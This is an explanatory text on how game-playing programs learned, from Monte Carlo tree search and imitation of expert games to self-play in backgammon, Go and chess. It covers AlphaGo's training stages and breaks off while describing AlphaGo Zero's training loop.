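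An average can also be badly misleading. Suppose Black can play A or B, and White has ten replies to each. After A, nine of the replies lose for White, but the tenth captures an important group and wins. Random playouts choose each reply equally often, so A gets an average of (9 − 1)/10 = +0.8. After B, Black can always win with correct play but wins only 75% of random playouts, for an average of +0.5. The program chooses A and loses to any opponent who sees the tenth reply.

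| Black's move | Playout average | Value with perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | −1 |
| B | +0.5 | +1 |

White's replies in the simulation have to improve, because more playouts of the same kind only make the +0.8 estimate more precise.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, combined playouts with a search tree, a method he called Monte Carlo tree search. The tree begins with the current position, and each position in it keeps a count of visits and wins. Gelly and colleagues divide each simulation into four steps. First, the program follows the most promising moves from the current position until it leaves the tree. It then plays the rest of the game with a simple random policy. Next, it updates the counts for every position it passed through in the tree. Finally, it adds one new position to the tree, the first that the playout reached.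 The program repeats these steps until it runs out of time.

During the descent, the program needs to concentrate on good moves without giving up too early on moves that have merely been unlucky. A widely used rule, called UCT, was introduced by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári in 2006. When Black is to move, the program follows the move with the highest value of

W/n + C √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W is their total outcome for Black, and N is the number that have passed through the position. The first part is the average outcome. The second is a bonus for moves with few trials, and the constant C controls its size. When White is to move, the program subtracts the bonus and follows the move with the lowest value.

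For example, let C = 1 and N = 100. One move has been tried 80 times with an average of +0.3, and a second move has been tried 20 times with an average of +0.1. Their bonuses are 0.24 and 0.48, so their totals are 0.54 and 0.58. The next simulation follows the second move, although its average is lower.

This rule can correct the mistake about move A. At first the simulations spread over White's ten replies, but the tenth keeps winning for White, so the program selects it more and more often. If 910 of the first 1,000 simulations after A use the tenth reply, and 10 use each of the other nine, the average for A falls to (90 − 910)/1,000 = −0.82, and the program then prefers B. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, if C is large enough, the estimates converge to the optimal values. This may take a very long time, and a search can end without finding a refutation that lies many moves deep.

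Go programmers found ways to get more information from each simulation. With 200 possible moves, 1,000 simulations provide only five trials of each. But a move that is good now is often still good several turns later, and a playout covers most of the board. Rapid action value estimation (RAVE) therefore evaluates a move using every simulation in which the same player makes it at any later point. That may be several hundred of the 1,000. A nearby fight can change the value of a move completely, so RAVE gives this shared evidence less weight as direct trials accumulate. In the program MoGo, it worked so well that the best setting for C was zero.

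Better playouts also helped. MoGo's playouts chose at random among moves that matched hand-made patterns, and other programs used expert games to set the weights of their patterns. But Gelly and colleagues warn that a stronger playout policy can make the whole program weaker. A policy that is too predictable repeats the same errors in every playout, and a stronger policy may also run more slowly.

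Playing strength improved greatly. By 2012 the program Zen had reached 4 dan on KGS, nine ranks above the best of the older programs and within the top 5% of the server's roughly 30,000 ranked players. On the 9×9 board, Fuego beat Zhou Junxun, a top professional, in an even game in 2009. On the full board, programs still needed large handicaps against professionals. MoGo beat Kim Myungwan with nine stones in 2008, and Zen beat Aoba Kaori with six stones in 2010. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former champion, with four stones.

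How the programs evaluated positions shaped their style of play. According to *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero*, they steered towards large, simple territories, which random playouts could evaluate reliably, and had trouble in sharp fights that depended on a precise sequence of moves. They also learned nothing lasting from their simulations, because a basic program of this kind builds its tree only for the game in progress.

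In 2014 Crazy Stone played a match without a handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, and won the first game by 1.5 points but lost the match. AlphaGo, which beat the European champion the following year, still used playouts but combined their results with estimates from a trained value network. AlphaGo Zero later searched without playouts.

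## Learning to judge positions from expert games

Strong players can often see at a glance which moves deserve attention and who is ahead, but they can't write that judgment down as a formula. Their recorded games contain some of it, because each move shows what a strong player chose in that position. A program can use these records for supervised learning, in which a network adjusts its parameters to reproduce given answers. The answer for each position is the move the player chose, so the program doesn't have to work out which moves were responsible for a game's result.

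### Copying a backgammon expert

Backgammon players roll dice and race their pieces around a board, and a player who lands on an opponent's lone piece sends it back to the start. The dice allow so many continuations that a program can't search far ahead, so it depends heavily on its judgment of positions. For *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, in the late 1980s, Tesauro and Sejnowski collected 3,202 positions, each with a roll of the dice. Tesauro, a strong player, scored moves in them from −100 (worst) to +100 (best). He couldn't score every legal move, so the team gave some of the others random scores between −65 and +35, assuming that a move he had passed over was probably bad.

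The best network beat Gammontool, a conventional program, in nearly 60% of games, but good examples were hard to produce. Positions from ordinary play repeated the common principles many times and rarely illustrated the uncommon ones, so the team had to design extra positions to fill the gaps. The network won a 20-game match against Tesauro by 11 to 9, but it made serious mistakes in nine of those games and was lucky to win five of the nine. Tesauro and Sejnowski expected it to win only 35–40% of games against him in the long run.

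Experts compare moves more naturally than they score them. Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, therefore used 400 recorded games in which he had played both sides. For each roll, the program took the position after his move, paired it with the position after each alternative (there were usually about 20), and learned that his was better. The network computes one number, V, for each position in a pair, and its output is in effect

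1 / (1 + e^(−(V(a) − V(b))))

The new network's output is close to 1 when position a looks much better than position b, and close to 0 when it looks much worse. On the largest and hardest class of positions, the network agreed with Tesauro's choice 65% of the time, compared with 58% for a network that scored moves. It also beat Gammontool in 64% of games, compared with 59% for the move-scoring network, and its blunders were rarer and easier to understand.

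V is an evaluation function that the program learned without anyone scoring a position. But it reflects only which positions Tesauro preferred. Adding 10 to every V would leave every comparison the same, so V can rank two positions but doesn't measure either side's chance of winning. The training did not use the results of the 400 games, and it treated Tesauro's moves as correct even for the side that lost.

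Tesauro's program Neurogammon also learned from 400 games that he had played against himself. In 1989 it won the backgammon competition at the first Computer Olympiad in London with five wins and no losses. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) describes it as the first learning program to win a tournament. Its inputs included hand-designed features as well as the number of pieces at each location. Even so, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) rated it a strong intermediate player, well below the best humans.

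### Predicting expert moves in Go

Internet servers had recorded huge numbers of Go games, so researchers didn't have to label positions by hand. A move-prediction network takes in a position and gives a probability for each point on the board. Its accuracy is the share of positions in which the expert played the move the network gave the highest probability. A random guess among about 250 legal moves would be right 0.4% of the time.

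Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, report that earlier predictors improved from 25% accuracy in 2003 to 41% in 2013. Their own networks reached 41.1% on one collection of games and 44.4% on another. They used convolutional networks with several layers, each of which applies its own small pattern detectors at every point on the board.

The earlier predictors were poor players. GNU Go, the hand-built program, consistently beat the 2003 network. A predictor trains on positions from expert games, but in its own games both players make worse moves than experts do, so play soon reaches unfamiliar positions. Clark and Storkey therefore left the previous moves out of their network's input. A network that sees the last move can predict well by choosing a point near it, but this depends on an expert having made that move.

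*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) appeared in the same month and described a larger, 12-layer network. Trained on games from KGS, it predicted 55% of expert moves. Aja Huang, a team member and 6-dan amateur, predicted about 52% on a sample of the same positions. The expert's move was among the network's ten most likely choices 94% of the time, so a search limited to those ten would seldom miss it. Without any search, the network beat GNU Go in 97% of games.

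The KGS records contained more games by weaker players than by stronger ones, and a network trained on all of them would mostly imitate the weaker players. Maddison and colleagues solved this by including the player's rank in the input. After training, they could set the same network to play like a 1-dan or a 9-dan player. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games at the 1-dan setting and 68% at the 9-dan setting.

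The network predicted moves about as well as a 6-dan amateur, but it won only 11% of games against Pachi, a tree-search program of about 2 dan. Prediction accuracy gives every move the same weight, while in a game one mistake in a fight can outweigh many good routine moves.

### AlphaGo's first stage: imitation

AlphaGo combined move prediction with self-play and search. Silver and colleagues trained its main networks in three stages, beginning with a policy p_σ that imitated human players. They used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players of 6 to 9 dan, and set aside a million of the positions for testing. For a position s in which the human played a, the training changed the network's parameters σ by

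Δσ ∝ ∇ ln p_σ(a | s)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". This update is REINFORCE with every outcome set to +1, so the policy imitates the loser's moves as much as the winner's. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of the human moves in the test positions. It was a larger network that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. For its matches, AlphaGo used a smaller network that predicted 55.4% but took only 4.8 milliseconds per position, compared with 55.3 for the larger one. The larger network won 69% of games against the smaller one when both played without search, but only 5% when each guided AlphaGo's search, because it took so much longer on each position.

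Playouts need even faster moves, so the team used 8 million positions from another server to train a simple policy based on small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but took two millionths of a second to choose a move.

### Second stage: playing to win

The imitating policy had learned to agree with people, which is not the same as winning. Silver and colleagues therefore made a copy of it, p_ρ, and trained the copy through self-play. In each batch of games it faced an opponent picked at random from a pool of its earlier versions, and every 500 batches the team added the current version to the pool. The variety kept the policy from learning tricks that worked against only one opponent. After each game, every move a that the policy had made in a position s changed its parameters by

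Δρ ∝ z ∇ ln p_ρ(a | s)

where z is the game's outcome. This is REINFORCE with no baseline. In a second run of the whole procedure, the team used the value network as the baseline, which made the policy slightly stronger.

This stage took one day and 1.28 million games, played in 10,000 batches of 128. The new policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitating policy. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, compared with 11% for the best earlier network trained only on expert moves. Imitation probably made this short training possible. Both sides could already play well, so the result of a game depended on more than who made the last gross blunder.

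### Third stage: learning who is ahead

The self-play policy could choose good moves, but AlphaGo also needed to evaluate the positions that its search reached. The third network, v_θ, estimated the outcome of a position when p_ρ played both sides. For each training position s with result z, the change in its parameters was

Δθ ∝ (z − v_θ(s)) ∇ v_θ(s)

If the network predicts +0.2 in a position and the player to move goes on to win, the error is +0.8, and the update raises the prediction.

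Silver and colleagues first tried to train the value network on the human games, which supplied 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 results, or about 184 positions per result. Neighbouring positions from one game differ by a single stone, so the network could recognise the game and reduce its error by memorising who had won, without learning what a winning position looks like. The network overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples so closely that it did badly on new ones. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on the test games.

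Move prediction suffered much less from this problem because each position had its own move to predict, while each game had only one result. The 12-layer network that Maddison and colleagues trained had 2.3 million adjustable parameters, or about 14 for each game in the KGS collection. Using only one position from each human game would have removed the repetition but left just 160,000 examples.

Self-play could provide as many separate results as the team had time to generate. They produced more than 30 million games and kept one position from each. For every game, the program picked a random number between 1 and 450. If it picked 100, for example, the imitating policy played the first 99 moves, the program chose the 100th at random from the legal moves, and p_ρ played both sides to the end. The training example was the position after the random move, together with the final result.

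The random move and the imitating policy made the positions more varied. Because p_ρ played every move after the recorded position, the game's result was a fair sample of the value the network was supposed to learn. The method discarded almost every position in each game because the network would otherwise have overfitted to those games, as it had with the human ones. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that a game has about 200 positions, so 150,000 self-play games would have been enough to produce 30 million positions if all of them had been kept.

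With the new data, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on test positions, so the network was now memorising few results. The fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the first figure comes from human games and the second from self-play games, which may be easier to predict. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes CGI, a program for which a team in Taiwan rebuilt most of AlphaGo's method. The team trained a value network on 30 million self-play games and tested it on games between people. Its error was 0.354, on a scale where calling every position even would give 0.5. If AlphaGo's errors are on the same scale, this is only slightly better than 0.37. The gap between training and test errors, which was 0.18 with human results and 0.008 with self-play, is better evidence of memorisation.

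Despite this failure, human results can still contain useful information about value. For the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained a later network on the KGS games to predict both moves and results. They gave the value error a hundredth of its usual weight, so that the network's shared layers learned mainly from predicting moves. Its value errors were 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on the test games. The two papers may scale their errors differently, but the small gap between training and test error shows that this network hardly memorised the results.

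### What the human games supplied

In the 2016 program, human games taught AlphaGo which moves to consider, while its learned evaluation came from the results of self-play.

| Part of AlphaGo | Training data | What it learned | Use during a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy | 28.4 million positions from human games | The human's next move | Choosing which moves to search |
| Fast policy | 8 million positions from human games | The human's next move | Playing out positions to the end |
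| Self-play policy | 1.28 million games against earlier versions | Moves that win | None |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game | The outcome | Evaluating positions |

Human games also influenced the value network indirectly. The self-play policy started as a copy of the imitating policy, which also played the early moves of every game in the value network's training data. The network therefore learned mostly about positions that could arise from humanlike play, although all the results it learned from came from self-play.

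### How the search used the networks

AlphaGo's Monte Carlo tree search favoured moves that the imitating policy considered likely. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search reached after the move, P is the probability that the imitating policy gives the move, n and N count simulations as in the UCT formula, and c is a constant, set to 5. The bonus depends on P, unlike the one in UCT, so the search can spend most of its time on a few plausible moves out of 250.

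Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when P came from the imitating policy than when it came from the self-play policy, although the self-play policy was the stronger player. They suggested that this was probably because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the best one. The formula shows how this could affect the search. If two moves have the same Q, the search first tries the less likely one after about P₁/P₂ visits to the other. With probabilities of 40% and 1%, that takes about 40 visits. With 99% and 0.01%, it takes about 9,900, so the search might never reveal that the favourite was a mistake.

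AlphaGo played better when its value network learned from games played by the stronger self-play policy than when it learned from games played by the policy trained to imitate experts.

When a simulation reached a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo combined two estimates of it:

V = (1 − λ) v_θ + λ z

The first is the value network's prediction, and the second is the result of one playout by the fast policy. With λ = 0.5, a prediction of +0.4 and a lost playout would give V = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The search averaged V over many simulations, so one unlucky playout had little effect.

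To compare these estimates, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo on a single machine with five seconds per move. In some versions, a much simpler policy that matched small patterns took the place of the imitating network. These are the Elo ratings:

| Evaluation | With the imitating network | With the simpler policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and playouts | 2890 | 2077 |
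| Playouts only | 2416 | 1457 |
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 |

With the imitating network guiding the search, playouts alone did better than the value network alone, but with the simpler policy, the value network alone did better. The mixture was best in both cases, and the full program won at least 95% of its games against every other version. The value network approximates the results of games between strong players but can be wrong about a position, while a playout has an exact result but comes from weak play. One prediction by the value network was nearly as accurate as the average of many playouts by p_ρ and needed 15,000 times less computation.

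Replacing the imitating network with the simpler policy lowered the full program's rating by 813 points, more than removing either estimate did. The drop shows how much the search depended on choosing good moves to examine. It does not measure the total contribution of human games, because the fast policy for playouts had also learned from them.

The single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, the version that ran on many machines beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal games.

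### AlphaGo Lee's repeated training

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, trained its value network on fast games that the full program played against itself using search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. The team repeated this process several times. A better value network made the search stronger, and the stronger search produced games whose results were closer to those of good play.

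In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call this repetition a first step towards learning without human games. The essay *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* describes the original AlphaGo as a single round of the same cycle, carried out by hand. The team trained networks on games, then added search to make a player stronger than the networks. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and the version that had beaten Fan Hui was rated 3,144. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Lee should win about 97% of games between the two. Its networks were also larger and trained for longer, so the repeated self-play doesn't explain all of the improvement.

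### The case for and against expert data

Expert games give a program a fast start, because a recorded game of Go contains about 184 moves to learn from but only one result. The positions in expert games are also sensible, whereas a program that begins with random moves has to learn from a great many positions that no competent player would reach. In the AlphaGo Zero paper's controlled comparison, the network that learned from human games played better at first, but the self-play program overtook it within a day.

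The work of collecting expert examples depends on whether people already keep suitable records. Tesauro had to score thousands of backgammon moves, or play hundreds of games against himself, before his networks could learn anything. AlphaGo's team could use 160,000 games that strong amateurs had already played. Few other tasks have a comparable archive, and a newly invented game has none.

A network that imitates strong players usually plays worse than they do. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that AlphaGo's policy network, without search, was better than about 95% of human players, which still left it far below professionals. AlphaGo made up the difference with a large amount of search.

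Experts can also be wrong, and copying them may limit how good a program can become, though not necessarily to the level of the best player in the data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict moves in online chess games, using only players rated up to a chosen limit. When the networks nearly always played the move they rated most probable, those with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network with a limit of 1500 did no better than the players it had learned from.

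The likely reason is that choosing the most probable move works like a vote. Suppose ten players face the same position, and four find the best move while the other six each make a different mistake. A program that copies their moves in proportion plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that voting can beat the best of the experts but copying in proportion never can. The vote helps only when the mistakes differ, because if the six players all make the same mistake, the program will make it every time.

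Experts sometimes share the same mistakes. Tesauro noted in 1995 that backgammon and Othello players had substantially changed how they judged positions over the previous 20 years, and had rejected many beliefs that experts once held almost unanimously.

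## Early self-play programs in backgammon and Go

Tesauro's early backgammon networks learned from his own moves, including his mistakes. For his next program, TD-Gammon, he supplied no moves. One network played both sides of every game and learned from the results.

### How TD-Gammon trained itself

In the simplest version, the network takes a position and estimates the probability that White will win. In the first experiments, the input was just the number of pieces each side had at each location. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, started at random values.

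On each turn the program rolls the dice and uses the network to score the position each legal move leads to. White plays the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest. The program never chooses a move at random, so all the variety in its games comes from the dice.

After each move, the program applies temporal-difference learning, which shifts each estimate towards the next one. For a network with weights w, the change is

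Δw = α (V_{t+1} − V_t) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇V_k

V_t is the estimate for position t, and the sum covers every position in the game so far, from k = 1 to t. ∇V_k is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro set α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7, so each correction weakens by 30% with every position further back in the game.

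When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate, with 1 for a White win and 0 for a Black win. This is the only step that corrects the estimates using something other than the network's own output, and Samuel's checkers program lacked it.

Tesauro had good reasons to expect self-play to fail in backgammon. Competent players finish a game in 50 to 60 moves, but players moving at random often need several hundred or even several thousand. Early in training, nearly every correction moves one meaningless estimate towards another. The network also uses its estimates to choose its moves, and the correct estimates depend on those moves, so no theory ruled out that it could settle on estimates that matched its own bad play.

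### From random play to the level of the best humans

Within a few thousand games, the network learned to hit the opponent's lone pieces, protect its own, and build points, which are locations where two or more of its pieces keep the opponent from landing. Subtler ideas appeared after tens of thousands of games.

The best network with only the raw board as input had 40 hidden units, the nodes between input and output. It trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. After training, it won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, up from about 1%. The best raw-board network trained on more than 15,000 expert positions won 59.4%. When the two networks played each other 10,000 times, the self-taught one won 55%. It also won half of 10,000 games against Neurogammon, which had hand-designed features. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning puts the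 training at 300,000 games, but Tesauro gives that figure for a larger network with added features.

The self-taught network tended to race and play tactically, while the expert-trained one tended to block, as human experts do. Tesauro thought the self-taught network's style might be an advantage, because blocking leads to complicated positions that the expert-trained network couldn't evaluate well. A network that learns from its own games may never learn the experts' strategy, but it is trained on the positions that its own strategy produces.

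For the versions that played against top humans, Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to the input. Human knowledge therefore did enter the program, as a description of the board, though no human move did. Version 2.0 also trained for much longer and looked ahead to the opponent's replies. These are the results from Tesauro's 1995 account:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
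| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | Lost by 13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | Lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | Lost by 1 point |

A backgammon game can be worth more than one point, because some wins count double and players can raise the stakes. Luck with the dice also strongly affects the score over a few dozen games, so expert analysis of the moves is at least as useful as the scores. Robertie, a former world champion, thought TD-Gammon 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, examined dozens of its games and called its positional judgment "far better than mine". Both found errors in its endgames, where a person could calculate the right play.

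TD-Gammon also changed how people open the game. For 30 years, experts who began with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. The opponent might hit it, but if not, the player could quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon preferred to move one of the two rearmost pieces, from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992, Robertie published the program's analysis, which was based on thousands of playouts of each option with different dice. TD-Gammon made the moves in these playouts, so the results could have reflected its misjudgments. But a few top players tried the new move and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from tournament play.

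The program played this well even though its estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and a master often has to choose between moves that differ by much less. Tesauro explained that the candidate positions on any turn are nearly identical, so the network makes nearly the same error on all of them and can still rank them correctly.

### Why backgammon suited the method

The dice in backgammon force a program to explore different positions. Without them, two copies of a network that always play the moves they rate highest would repeat the same game until the weights changed. Tesauro warned that such a program might learn a terrible strategy that looked sound in the few positions it reached. Earlier researchers had run into similar problems in checkers and Go.

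Even random players eventually finish a game of backgammon, because pieces never move backward unless an opponent hits them. In a game that allowed endless repetition, two random players might never reach a result, and the network would have nothing to learn from.

The dice in backgammon also mean that moving one piece usually changes the chance of winning by a small amount, and a network can learn a smooth function like this fairly easily. In chess or Go, moving one piece or adding one stone can turn a certain win into a loss.

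Backgammon can be played fairly well with a linear evaluation, which gives each piece on each location a fixed value and adds the values up, regardless of what else is on the board. Such an evaluation can express rules such as "lone pieces are bad" and "points are good". Tesauro found that the network learned this linear part first, and that this part alone played better than a typical human beginner. The network could then learn the exceptions. For example, holding the 7 point is useful early in the game, when it blocks the opponent, but becomes a liability once the player's other pieces are home. Tesauro doubted that chess or Go would offer such an easy start, because the value of a piece in those games depends much more on the pieces around it.

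### A simpler way to learn backgammon

If backgammon is so forgiving, temporal-difference learning may deserve less of the credit. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested this by replacing it with hill-climbing. They used a network much like Tesauro's, with 3,980 weights that all started at zero. In each round, the program made a copy of the current champion, added small random changes to the copy's weights, and played the two against each other. If the challenger won three games out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. The procedure did not identify which moves had mattered.

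Luck was the main difficulty, because a weak challenger can easily win a few games of backgammon. Pollack and Blair had the players swap sides and replay each game with the same dice, and they later required a challenger to win five games out of six, then seven out of eight. When a challenger succeeded, they moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way toward the challenger's, which limited the damage from a lucky win.

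After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best player that Pollack and Blair produced won about 45%. They considered this similar to Tesauro's 1992 results and concluded that his learning rule had helped but wasn't essential. They attributed more of the success to backgammon itself and to self-play.

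In one test, Pollack and Blair replaced self-play with fixed opponents. Against a weak opponent, the learner improved quickly at first, then slowed as it began to win most games. Against a strong one, it improved very slowly until it could win often enough to learn. The same procedure with self-play did better than the versions with fixed opponents, because the opponent improved along with the learner and the chance of winning stayed near 50%.

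The other test measured how long the outcome of a backgammon game stays uncertain. Pollack and Blair's program took positions from its own games and played each one to the end 200 times with different dice rolls. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move could still affect the result. In Monopoly, an early lead in property tends to grow, so a program may learn little about good play from later decisions.

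Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) that his results and Pollack and Blair's were not similar at all. He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval. The one closest in design to Pollack and Blair's won 56% of its games, and the 40-unit network won 60%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and the 40–45% won by Pollack and Blair's network corresponded to 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

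Tesauro also repeated the hill-climbing experiment, and his network won no more than 41% of its games against Pubeval. The weights stayed so small that the network could act only as a linear evaluation, which would explain why it never overtook Pubeval, itself a linear program. This was Tesauro's working hypothesis, and it fits what both sides found. Self-play at backgammon gives a good enough signal for a network to learn simple ideas through random changes to its weights, but ideas that depend on context seem to have required a better learning rule.

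### The same method in Go

Go has no dice, and adding up fixed values for stones doesn't show which groups will live. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski tried temporal-difference learning on a 9×9 board in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994) and described the work more fully in *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001).

Their first network closely followed Tesauro's approach. It had one input for each point on the board, 40 hidden units and a single output, which predicted the difference between the players' scores. Because Go has no dice to vary the games, the program chose moves at random, favoring those it rated higher, and reduced the randomness as training went on. The network needed 659,000 games to narrowly surpass Wally, a weak free program.

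The team then trained a new network on the outcome at each point of the board instead of on one total. Stones mostly stay where players put them, so a finished board shows who won each part of it as well as who won the game. The network had an output for every point, which received +1 or −1 when a player captured a stone there or when the point ended up as one side's territory. A 9×9 game could therefore provide feedback on up to 81 points. If Black loses the game but wins a fight in one corner, the network can learn that Black's stones there were well placed.

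The new network also used the same small pattern detectors across the whole board, so it didn't have to learn each pattern separately at each location. It had fewer than 500 weights. Trained by self-play, it surpassed Wally after 3,000 games, while the first network had needed about 220 times as many. Schraudolph and colleagues changed the feedback and the network's design together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

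The network improved further when it trained against better opponents. The team trained another copy against Wally, replacing some of Wally's moves with random ones and adjusting the proportion to keep the games even. This copy soon outperformed the one trained by self-play. After about 2,000 games, however, both copies were adapting too closely to their training opponents, and their results against the commercial program Many Faces of Go got worse. The team then switched the Wally-trained copy to playing against Many Faces itself. After another 1,000 games, it could reliably beat Many Faces set to level 2 or 3 out of 20, where the program did almost no deep lookahead.

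NeuroGo, which Enzenberger (1996) described in *The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network*, learned only from games against itself but started with substantial built-in knowledge of Go. The program treated each connected chain of stones as a unit and gave the network the number of empty points next to it, whether a ladder could capture it, and where eyes might form. A separate procedure identified groups that could never be captured and overrode the network's evaluation of them. After about 4,500 games on a 9×9 board, the largest version played as well as Many Faces at level 8. A later version could compete with the best commercial programs on the small board, but those programs were still weak by human standards.

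*Reinforcement Learning of Local Shape in the Game of Go* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2007) describes a program later named RLGO. The program received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and it evaluated a position by adding up learned values for small patterns of stones. The patterns ranged from a single point to a 3×3 square, and the program had about 1.5 million weights. Two versions learned by playing each other, starting on a 5×5 board and moving to a larger one whenever both won 90% of their games against a simple test opponent.

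The Go program RLGO learned from wins and losses alone that a lone stone in the corner is bad, that connected stones are strong, and that certain corner shapes make two eyes. It was rated 1070 on an internet server for 9×9 Go programs when it used only patterns. Adding information about the empty points around each stone raised its rating to 1140, and adding search raised it to 1210. A random player was rated about −170 and the best program 1860. At 1210, RLGO should win about 2% of games against the best program.

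The program's main weakness was that it evaluated the board only through 3×3 patterns. It often added stones to a group that could not survive, because the new stones made good local shapes. More self-play could make each pattern's value more accurate, but a sum of those values cannot directly represent whether a large group can make two eyes.

Silver, Sutton and Müller (2012), in *Temporal-difference search in computer Go*, partly overcame this. They argued that it was too hard to fit one accurate value function to every position in Go, so RLGO retrained its pattern values during each game. Before each move, it played against itself from the current position for a few seconds. A pattern that is usually good could then receive a low value in a fight where it fails. This retraining raised RLGO's rating by around 500 points. RLGO also beat a basic Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't share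 what it learns between similar positions, when both used the same number of simulated games. Gelly and Silver (2011) combined the two approaches by using values learned through self-play as starting estimates for new positions in the search tree.

Liu and Wang (2026) returned to training without search in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*. Their program, QZero, started with no human games and trained for five months, using one network both to evaluate moves and to improve its play.

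### KnightCap's rated opponents

Chess programs had a better starting point than Go programs, since counting pieces already gives a useful evaluation. In *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) describe KnightCap, a program with thousands of adjustable weights. They set the piece values by hand and all its other weights to zero, then let it play people and other programs on an internet chess server.

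KnightCap had to search many moves ahead, so its evaluation mattered most for positions at the end of the search. The team therefore applied temporal-difference learning to the final position of the best line the search found on each turn, rather than to the position on the board. They also ignored most of the sudden improvements in its evaluation, since these often meant only that the opponent had blundered. In 308 games over three days, KnightCap's rating rose from about 1650 to 2150, the level of a human master.

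For comparison, Baxter and colleagues trained another copy from the same starting point by having it play 600 games against itself. This copy then scored only 11% in 100 games against the one that had learned online, a gap of about 360 points by the Elo formula.

Stronger online opponents steered KnightCap into positions that it wrongly rated as good, which exposed the mistakes it most needed to correct. People on the server also preferred opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap faced better players as it improved. In self-play, both sides misjudged the same positions, so neither exposed the other's mistakes. They also repeated much the same games, because KnightCap always chose the move it rated highest.

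The starting weights also mattered, because playing good opponents could not quickly make up for poor ones. When Baxter and colleagues set every weight to the value of a pawn, KnightCap began at a rating of about 1250 and gained only 300 points in more than 1,000 online games.

The comparison put self-play at a disadvantage, because TD-Gammon's best early network had trained for more than 300 times as many games, and the dice had made those games different from one another. Baxter and colleagues also mention a 1997 experiment by Beal and Smith, in which a chess program learned sensible piece values from about 2,000 games of self-play with some random moves added. Silver and colleagues report that self-play in checkers produced weights for the champion program Chinook that performed as well as the weights experts had spent five years tuning by hand.

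## How AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses alone

NeuroGo and RLGO reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo was far stronger, but it had first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, used no human games and became much stronger than AlphaGo. Its designers put tree search inside the training loop. The program searched before every self-play move, and its network learned to predict both the moves the search selected and the winner of the game.

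### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with parameters θ. For a position s, the network gives a probability p for each of 362 moves (361 points and a pass) and a value v between −1 and +1, which estimates the outcome for the player to move. The input is the current arrangement of stones, the seven before it and the colour to play.

Training begins with random parameters, so the first probabilities and values are meaningless. Silver and colleagues describe a cycle with these steps:

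1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The probabilities p steer the search towards likely moves, and v replaces the playouts that AlphaGo used at the edge of the tree.
2. The program counts how many simulations tried each move in the current position. Each move's share of the visits is its search probability, π, and the program picks its move using these probabilities.
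3. When the game ends, the program scores the board by the rules to get the result z.
4. For every position in the game, the program stores the position, its search probabilities and the final result for the player to move.
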